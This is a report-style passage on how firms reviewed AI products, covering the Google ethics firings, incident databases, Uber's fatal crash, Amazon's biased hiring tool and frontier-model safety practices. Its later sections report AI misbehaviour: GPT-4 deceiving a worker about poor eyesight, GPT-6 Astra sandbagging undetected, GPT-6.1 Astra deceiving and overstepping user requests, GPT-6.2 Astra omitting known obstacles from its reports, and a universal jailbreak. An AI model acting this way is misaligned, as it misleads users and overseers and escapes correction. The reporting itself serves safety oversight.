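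Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reported that Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru in late November to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several members of her team. Kacholia had Gebru's manager read Gebru a list of criticisms but told him not to send it. Gebru offered to take her name off if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a transition period. She also emailed a staff mailing list, accusing Google of silencing marginalised people. Google ended her employment at once, citing parts of that email. Google says she resigned, but Gebru says it fired her.

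Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the team had shared the paper one day before its deadline instead of the two weeks Google required, and had ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told public relations and policy staff about the paper before she started it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. The conference later accepted the paper.

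Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. In a statement to Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021), Google accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

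These events are imperfect evidence about audits. The dispute concerned a research paper and followed years of conflict over how Google treated women and Black employees, and Google said it fired Mitchell for misconduct. The Ethical AI team had also had some influence. For example, it helped persuade Google to restrict its face recognition service. But the case shows that executives could overrule in-house critics without telling them who had objected. According to Simonite, Google's explanation was that managers feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company. Such secrecy would make it hard to run an audit that relies on trust in a visible procedure.

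Other Google researchers had met similar pressure. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) revealed a "sensitive topics" review, which employees said had begun that June. The topics included bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, reviewers asked researchers not to portray Google's technology negatively. The reporters, Dave and Dastin, could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review. In one of these cases, a co-author, Nicholas Carlini, complained that company lawyers had changed "dangers" to "risks". Google replied that it had corrected legal terms and did not object to the subject.

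Google investigated Gebru's exit but did not release its findings. Dean apologised for a lack of sensitivity, and the company promised a simpler publication process and new procedures for sensitive departures, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). At a staff meeting covered in Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), Dean called the sensitive topics review "confusing" and said a senior colleague would clarify its rules. Teams were already testing a questionnaire to identify risky projects, and managers said most papers would need no extra vetting. Google later wrote that it had made research review more consistent and transparent.

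Clearer rules did not necessarily make researchers more independent. A Google source told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Deborah Raji, joint lead author of the SMACTR paper, told him that "the true accountability needs to come from the outside".

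## What incident databases and postmortems show about why failures shipped

Companies seldom published their reviews, so anyone who wants to know why a harmful product passed has to work backwards from the failure. Journalists reported many of the failures, and several organisations have gathered those reports into databases. The company or an outside investigator also wrote a postmortem for a few failures. Researchers have interviewed employees about the checks they ran or tried to run.

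### How the databases collect failures

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Its founder, Sean McGregor, modelled it on aviation safety databases, which let airlines and manufacturers learn from one another's accidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how it works. Anyone can submit a news report through a web form. Editors check the report and group all coverage of the same event under one numbered incident, with between one and 58 reports per incident. An event qualifies if someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harm or a near miss. The editors record who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed.

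According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the editors file a harm that could happen but hasn't yet as an "issue", and a close repeat of a known incident as a "variant". Another scheme, Goals, Methods and Failures, covers technical causes such as too little training data. Such a cause explains a model's mistake, but not why nobody noticed it before launch.

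When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. A year later it had 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports. By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had reached 1618, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

The database probably holds a few hundred incidents from 2012–2020. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, as quoted by the website Globaia, found fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, and 362 in 2025. That puts the total for 2012–2020 below 900, and it is probably much lower because the database held only 962 incidents from all years in March 2025. The total is still growing because editors keep adding old events. At least one of the 148 incidents they added between May and July 2026 has a 2020 date.

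The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also draws on news articles. It separates incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could, and shows readers an AI-generated explanation of each decision. In autumn 2026 the monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The totals differ because the two projects define and collect events differently, and they do not measure how often AI fails. Another database, AIAAIC, also relies on the general and trade press.

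### What a count of failures leaves out

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) states that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts incidents because it depends on media reports. It probably misses more of the failures that a user can't capture in a single screenshot, such as a ranking model that serves one group slightly worse, than visible ones like an offensive label in a photo app.

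Editors' choices also affect the totals. In 2026 Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, searched the local press for earlier cases and added a large group of them. Atherton cautioned readers against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Trends in the totals call for the same caution. Reported incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, as Booth (2026) wrote in TIME, but people were also using far more AI, and the OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

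None of the databases records how many products each firm launched, so their incident counts can't be used to compare firms' incident rates. A company with 20 incidents from 2,000 launches has four times as many incidents as one with 5 from 100, but only a fifth of the incident rate.

Incident databases have no systematic record of launches that a review stopped, which makes it easy to underrate reviews. Suppose a firm reviews all its products, 100 of them have a serious fault, and the reviewers catch 80. The other 20 become incidents. A researcher who looks only at the database will see that every failed product had passed a review and may conclude that reviews are useless, although they prevented four-fifths of the failures.

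Incident databases occasionally include faults that firms caught themselves. The AI Incident Database groups 22 reports under inappropriate suggestions from Gmail's Smart Reply. In one of them, *Gmail smart compose*, Purtill (2018) wrote that an early version suggested "I love you" with "unnerving frequency". Google had described the same behavior as a quirk of an early prototype when it announced the feature in 2015. If Purtill meant the same version, the entry records a fault that Google's own testing caught.

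The database was supposed to help engineers avoid repeating mistakes. Richards and colleagues accept that it falls short of this aim because news reports rarely contain enough technical detail. The editors tried to fill the gap by asking companies to respond, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have received a response since the editors began tagging them in 2023. Many incidents in which a large technology firm had both built and deployed the system drew little or no formal response.

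Some researchers try to infer causes from existing reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent", describes work by Mylius (2024) that used language models to suggest possible causes. These suggestions may be plausible, but a model cannot recover facts that reporters didn't have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that identifying precise causes often requires a developer's internal data. Its example is whether the instructions given to human raters biased the feedback used to train a model, and news reports don't include those instructions.

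### Eleven failures and how they got through

The table sorts eleven well-known failures from 2012–2020 by how they got past each firm's checks. The failures are not a representative sample. "Inferred" marks a cause that the evidence suggests but nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed.

| Failure | Review known to have taken place | Was the harm in its scope? | How it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
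| Google Photos labels Black people "gorillas" (2015) | Yes, employees tried the app | Unknown | Tested on the wrong users (inferred) |
| Amazon's recruiting tool marks down women (2015) | Yes, staff found the bias | Yes | Unknown |
| Tay posts racist messages (2016) | Yes, user studies and stress tests | Abuse in general, but not this attack | Not tested |
| Alexa contest bot tells a customer to kill their foster parents (2017) | Yes, certification and staff trials | Yes | Unknown |
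| Google's comment classifier marks down words such as "gay" (2017) | None known | Unknown | Not tested by group (inferred) |
| Face analysis from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ fails on darker-skinned women (2017) | None known | Unknown | Not tested by group (inferred) |
| Facebook's ranking change rewards angry posts (2018) | Yes, live experiments were routine | No | Warning overruled |
| Uber's test car kills a pedestrian (2018) | Partly, road tests without a formal safety plan | In drivers' training, but not in the software's design | Changed after launch: Uber removed the second operator |
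| Amazon's face recognition matches members of Congress to mugshots (2018) | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Twitter's crop favours white people and women (2020) | Yes, 200 trials per comparison | Yes | Test too small (inferred) |
| Lee Luda makes hateful remarks (2020) | None known, though the firm blocked keywords | Unknown | Unknown |

Seven of the eleven products had gone through some kind of check. In four of them (Tay, the Alexa bot, Twitter's crop and Amazon's recruiting tool), staff were already looking for the general kind of harm that occurred, so adding "abuse" or "bias" to a checklist would have changed little. The quality of the test and how managers responded to the result mattered more.

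There is direct evidence for only three of the causes: Microsoft's admission of an oversight, Facebook's leaked documents and a federal investigation of Uber. But the warning documented at Facebook concerned only one part of the formula, the weight of emoji reactions, and Uber's crash had several causes.

### The investigation of Uber's fatal crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was a prototype, so the decision that mattered was to test it on public roads with one Uber employee behind the wheel to supervise.

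Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called the fatal self-driving car crash "incredibly sad news" and said the company was working with the police to understand what had happened (Sherman, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*). Nobody could expect a full explanation that day, but companies' later accounts are often incomplete too. When Microsoft apologised for Tay, for example, it did not say what its testers had missed.

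The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that does not assign blame or legal liability, investigated the Uber crash for 20 months. Its investigators interviewed employees and obtained the car's sensor logs, video from inside and outside the car, and Uber's staff records. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in the last seconds before the crash.

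| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, first stationary and then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and paused for one second |
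| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

Two design choices explain most of the delay. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a path from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. The sensors followed her for more than four seconds, but the software did not recognize that she was walking across the road.

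Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but the car gave no warning when the pause began. Afterwards, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so could avoid the collision entirely, not just to reduce the speed of an impact.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how the pause affected the impact speed. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39. Under the looser limit on the rate of increase that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at between 20 and 25 mph. Detecting her path sooner would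 have helped much more. In Uber's own simulation, its revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

The car had another safeguard, a Volvo emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing commands from the two systems. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but independent track tests in Britain also found that the standard car avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed considerably. The conflict between the systems was solvable, since Uber later changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which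 system should have priority.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two operators in each self-driving car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator with a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two operators per car, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB concluded that removing Uber's second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away someone who might have noticed the danger or reminded a colleague to pay attention.

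The operator in Tempe told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. They could reject this explanation only because they had records to check it against. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it, and records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme on her phone throughout the trip. She had looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

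Uber had a camera pointed at every operator but rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Finding 18 offenders through infrequent checks, on a Tempe staff of 254, might have been a reason to check more often. Investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

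The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division or formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing, so nobody outside Uber had to approve this arrangement.

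Five days before the fatal crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, emailed senior executives to warn that the software was dangerous and that some backup drivers lacked proper training, according to Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. The email also went to company lawyers, according to Fortune (2018). Miller wrote that "cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage". Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he proposed putting a second person back in each car, which Uber did after the crash.

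Miller described accidents "nearly every other day", but the records Uber gave the NTSB list 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months, or about two a month. In 33 of those, another vehicle hit Uber's. The records cover only cars that were driving themselves, so Miller may also have been counting accidents under human control. His email does not prove that executives overruled a warning, because they had only five days to act and it is unclear how they responded.

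Macrae (2022) identified 24 sources of risk, including cultural and organisational ones, from public accounts of this one crash. Richards and colleagues point out that this detail was available only because transport accidents have official investigators. No comparable agency was responsible for investigating Tay or Google Photos.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is the main account of Amazon's attempt to automate hiring. It relies on five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously, and it is less clear-cut than the common version, in which the company found bias and stopped.

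An Amazon team of about a dozen in Edinburgh began work in 2014 on software that would search the web for candidates and rate each from one to five stars. They built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models tracked about 50,000 terms. By 2015 the company realised that the scores for technical jobs favoured men. The software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

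Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms, but other words still correlated with gender. The software also favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". If a word adds one star to a score, and 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women use it, it raises men's average score by 0.3 stars and women's by 0.1, even though it doesn't mention gender. Engineers could not check all 50,000 terms for such differences by hand, and Dastin's sources said nobody could guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways.

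Comparing scores for equally qualified men and women would have measured the overall effect without anyone having to find the words responsible. It is not known whether Amazon did this. Amazon continued the project for more than a year after the discovery and disbanded the team by early 2017.

Amazon abandoned its recruiting software not only because it was biased but also because it worked poorly. It often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Dastin's sources said executives had lost hope in the project. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) also gave the lack of useful candidates as part of the explanation. The case therefore does not show whether Amazon would have abandoned a tool that discriminated but otherwise worked well, which would have been a much harder test of its reviewers.

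It is also unclear whether the tool affected anyone. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) called it a trial project. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. If a recruiter opened the five-star CVs first, women could have missed out on interviews even if the tool made no final decisions.

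Amazon published no postmortem, and the public learned of this only because former insiders talked to a reporter more than a year after the team was disbanded. Other firms may have quietly abandoned biased tools too, perhaps sooner and for better reasons, and those cases would not appear in any incident database. According to one source, a new team in Edinburgh tried again after the project ended, with a focus on diversity.

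### What employees told researchers

Four interview studies cover the end of the period and the years just after it. They can show whether the pressures at Uber and Facebook were unusual, but not why a particular product failed.

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed another 267 practitioners. Teams often learned of serious fairness problems after launch, from customer complaints or the press. Many had no data on their users' race or gender, so they could not compare error rates between groups. Others did not know which groups to check because nobody on the team belonged to the groups the product served badly. The interviewees described missing group tests as common, which makes the table's inferences about them more plausible.

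For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. Participants described fairness work as improvised and dependent on individuals who cared about it. Those individuals had to raise awkward questions on teams under pressure to ship quickly, and they worried that doing so would hurt their careers. Many thought a checklist would help by making the questions routine. They also feared that, without support from managers, colleagues would just tick the boxes.

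*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations on four continents. Most of the organisations acted only after something had gone wrong or outsiders had applied pressure. Employees often did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs. Performance reviews gave them little credit for it because companies rewarded results they could count, such as revenue or user numbers, and could not count the harms that employees had prevented.

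*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with about 25 people whom some companies had by then employed specifically to work on ethics. These specialists still lacked authority. In effect, product teams could reject their advice more easily than the specialists could block a launch. They had to persuade teams whose own success depended on launching, and they struggled to express ethical concerns in the metrics that companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a concern also carried a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

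The studies agree closely, although they used different samples and methods. However, people who agree to an interview about fairness or ethics tend to care about it, and few of the interviewees were the managers who made the final decisions. A manager might describe the same episode as a reasonable choice between competing risks. Microsoft researchers co-wrote both the Holstein and the Madaio studies, which probably helped them gain access but also meant that people inside the industry chose the questions. None of the studies measured how many launches went ahead despite an objection.

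Even so, the interviews are consistent with Facebook and Google having left several of their checks optional or advisory, because a team facing a deadline has a strong reason to skip a check that nobody requires.

### Could the firms have foreseen these failures?

Some failures may have shipped because nobody could reasonably have predicted them. Microsoft's Peter Lee made a similar argument after Tay. It is somewhat persuasive, since most tests miss very rare faults and publishers adapt to a new ranking formula only after launch.

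Hindsight also makes warnings look more useful than they were. Suppose employees object to 300 of a company's 1,000 launches, and 20 of the 1,000 go badly wrong. If the objections were no better than guesses, about six of the 20 failures would have an objection on file. A journalist could report those six as ignored warnings, while the other 294 objections would go unreported. Miller's email was detailed and correct about the second operator, but outsiders cannot tell how clearly it stood out without knowing how many similar emails Uber's executives received.

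The general kind of failure was much easier to foresee than its exact form. Researchers had documented people's abuse of chatbots a decade before Tay. Amazon knew that most of its past applicants were men before it trained a model to prefer people like them. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and the company used dummies to simulate this when it trained operators. The NTSB had also warned about inattentive drivers in 2017, the year before Herzberg's death, when it blamed a fatal crash in Florida partly on a driver's overreliance on automation. Uber removed the second operator from its test cars that autumn.

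A firm might also foresee a failure but find it too expensive to prevent. Twitter could have enlarged its cropping test at little cost. Uber's fixes were more demanding, but nine months after the crash it had a second operator back in each car, a camera that monitored attention and a working version of Volvo's braking system. It also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined the cars to a one-mile loop, which shows how much slower a more cautious programme would have been.

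Firms can also prepare for failures they cannot predict. The NTSB considered mistakes, including failures to recognise pedestrians, a normal part of developing software like Uber's. It criticised the company for removing the safeguards that would have limited the damage from such mistakes. A canary release would have been such a safeguard for Tay.

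## What frontier-model developers kept and added

OpenAI, then a research laboratory with about a hundred staff, tried releasing a language model in stages three years after Microsoft opened Tay to all of Twitter. It went on to build ChatGPT and a series of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models can write, program and answer questions, and recent ones carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers can't list all of a model's uses in advance, let alone the right output for each, so the lack of a specification is a bigger problem than it was for a face recogniser or a news feed.

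### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It withheld the full model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse, and published a version with 124 million parameters instead. OpenAI released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November.

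Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI looked for misuse and gave larger versions to outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little risk. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

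OpenAI's staged release only resembled a canary release. Its announcement referred to debates about responsible publication in biotechnology and computer security. A canary release gives a few users the finished model and lets engineers withdraw it, whereas OpenAI gave everyone a weaker model and could not recall any version that people had downloaded. Others could also get ahead of OpenAI's timetable, and in August 2019 two graduate students published their own replica of the full-size model before OpenAI released it.

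From GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept its most capable models on its own servers and let customers use them over the internet, so it could withdraw them. Developers now also stage access by what a model can do. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers could at first use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Two days before Astra's release, Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, had released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Limiting a product by use is closer to Google's rules for its celebrity recognition tool than to a canary release.

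### From model cards to system cards

The system card, the long safety and testing report that developers publish with a frontier model, descends from the model card. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2, and in a footnote to GPT-4's system card in March 2023, it credited both model cards and an earlier kind of system card as inspiration. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had used the name "system card" in 2022 for explanations of whole products that combine several models, such as Instagram's feed.

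Mitchell and colleagues had asked for model cards of one or two pages. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on dangerous capabilities begins on page 71, after chapters on subjects such as health, false statements and resistance to manipulation. Model cards concentrated on a model's error rates for different groups, while system cards also cover the filters and monitoring around a model and what happened when testers tried to misuse it.

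OpenAI revises its cards after launch. It made two additions to the GPT-6 Astra card in September (OpenAI, 2026). One gave the model's results on updated alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The other covered Dots, always-on agents that OpenAI had built on the model. Dots changed how people used the model, and a report written only for launch day would have left them out.

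System cards have the same two weaknesses as model cards. Readers have to trust the developer to be honest, and a card normally appears too late to influence the release.

### Red-teaming by experts

OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before launch. More than 50 experts took part, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and disinformation. The company took its definition of red-teaming from security work. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemical databases and search tools and used it to find a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug. The same steps could help someone find a substitute for a dangerous chemical. Testing for this risk requires a chemist to judge whether the help would work, unlike testing for insults, which ordinary online workers can recognise.

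Developers also continued to pay members of the public to provoke chatbots. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) described 38,961 attacks by such workers, a collection almost seven times as large as the one it cited from Xu and colleagues at Facebook.

Microsoft's AI red team, founded in 2018, later tested generative AI products and described the work in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Some of its findings were familiar kinds of security flaw. For example, an application that processed video used an outdated component through which an attacker could reach Microsoft's internal systems. Other tests were closer to the group-error tests of the 2010s. The team asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying gender, and checked which gender it drew in each role. The team also warned against treating red-teaming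 as a benchmark. Testers look for kinds of failure that nobody has measured yet, so the number they find does not give a failure rate.

Red-teaming has to start again when the product changes, but this doesn't always happen. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in 2026. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on a whole class of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to take OpenAI's word for the fix.

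### From ethics committees to deployment boards

Google's reviews of frontier models grew directly out of its principles reviews, which had been required for large language models since 2021. In its December 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google described a Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind that reviewed assessments of the models.

OpenAI had no comparable earlier committee. In October 2023 it described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that had to approve either company's release of models above a certain capability, such as GPT-4. Microsoft had run sensitive-use reviews for years, but that is weak evidence that the board developed from them.

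OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company, which recommends safeguards for a model. Senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the company's board oversees the decision. Executives also made the final decision at Google in 2018.

Google's reviewers asked whether the company should offer face recognition or credit scoring at all, whereas OpenAI's advisory group considers what level of protection a model needs before release. A committee with that task may examine risks much more closely, but it has less reason to ask whether anyone should build the product.

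### Tests in which a high score is bad news

Frontier-model developers added dangerous-capability tests, which measure skills that could help someone cause serious harm, such as finding unknown security flaws or planning work with a virus. A high score on these tests is a warning, whereas engineers in the 2010s wanted their models to score well. The tests had little precedent because no face recogniser or recommender could do such things.

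In an early case, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became the independent organisation METR, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help. Early versions could not do so effectively, though in one exercise the model persuaded an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. The centre did not test the final version.

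A model's safeguards can hide what it is able to do, so testers need a version without them. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. A photo classifier does not, though its accuracy can be misleading for many other reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

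### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets out which results from these tests require safeguards or require withholding a model. Anthropic published one in September 2023. That autumn, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if they lacked the right safeguards. OpenAI published its framework in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur in these policies, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests.

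OpenAI's framework sets two main thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

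A Critical rating does not ban a model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model it was developing. In September, it released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating. Given the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating its development systems more strictly, encrypting saved copies of the model and monitoring everything the model did.

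OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that a frontier model must now pass before employees can use it, because the model might do damage inside the company. In 2015, by contrast, Google had employees try its Photos app as a check before releasing it to the public.

Capability thresholds are harder to apply than the error-rate thresholds Breck and colleagues suggested. Engineers can calculate whether an error rate is below 5 per cent, but deciding whether a company has "sufficiently" reduced the risk of a cyberattack requires judgement. Most developers' frameworks also use phrases such as "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.

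Developers sometimes compare a new model with an old one instead of making a full argument. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues that the model shows no new worrying alignment properties and is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is sensible as long as the assessment of Fable 5 was right, but any mistake in it would carry over to the assessment of Opus 5.

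### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including by adversarial methods, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

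The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger firms must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must report their assessment of catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

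These laws go well beyond the privacy orders that American regulators imposed on Google and Facebook, since they cover a class of developers and deal with what models can do. But neither requires government approval before release. SB 53 sets no minimum standard of its own, so a developer with a weak framework could comply by following it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules. It also notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, unlike the legal duties, does not depend on how much computing is used in training. This matters because a developer may train a very capable model efficiently enough to stay below a legal threshold.

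### GPT-6.1 Astra, a gate that held

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the launch. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

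The decision meant giving up a model that Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described as an expected major improvement, especially on tasks it would carry out without human help. Deception and overstepping are most dangerous in those tasks because nobody is watching each step.

This was a full launch gate, and it is better documented than Google's refusal to release the chatbot Meena in 2020. Jain named the faults publicly, and OpenAI publishes the kinds of tests used to find them. For instance, the GPT-6 Astra card's section on deceiving users includes a test with a broken search tool, presumably to see whether the model admits that its search failed.

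It is less clear what standard the model had to meet. Jain cited kinds of behaviour rather than a score the model had missed, and deception is not one of the three categories with High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's framework. The company may have applied a fixed standard or made a judgement about this one model. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have announced the cancellation without the newspaper's report.

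The pre-release review did not block the whole series. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covered another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and included its own section on deceptive interactions. The company had a new flagship model three weeks later.

### One release from its system card

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The table gives the main results for Astra as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical commentary on the card.

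| What OpenAI assessed | Result for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity capability | Critical |
| Biological and chemical capability | High |
| AI self-improvement capability | High, a first for a model OpenAI had released |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse at first, so OpenAI adjusted which requests the model refuses |
| Alignment | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work |
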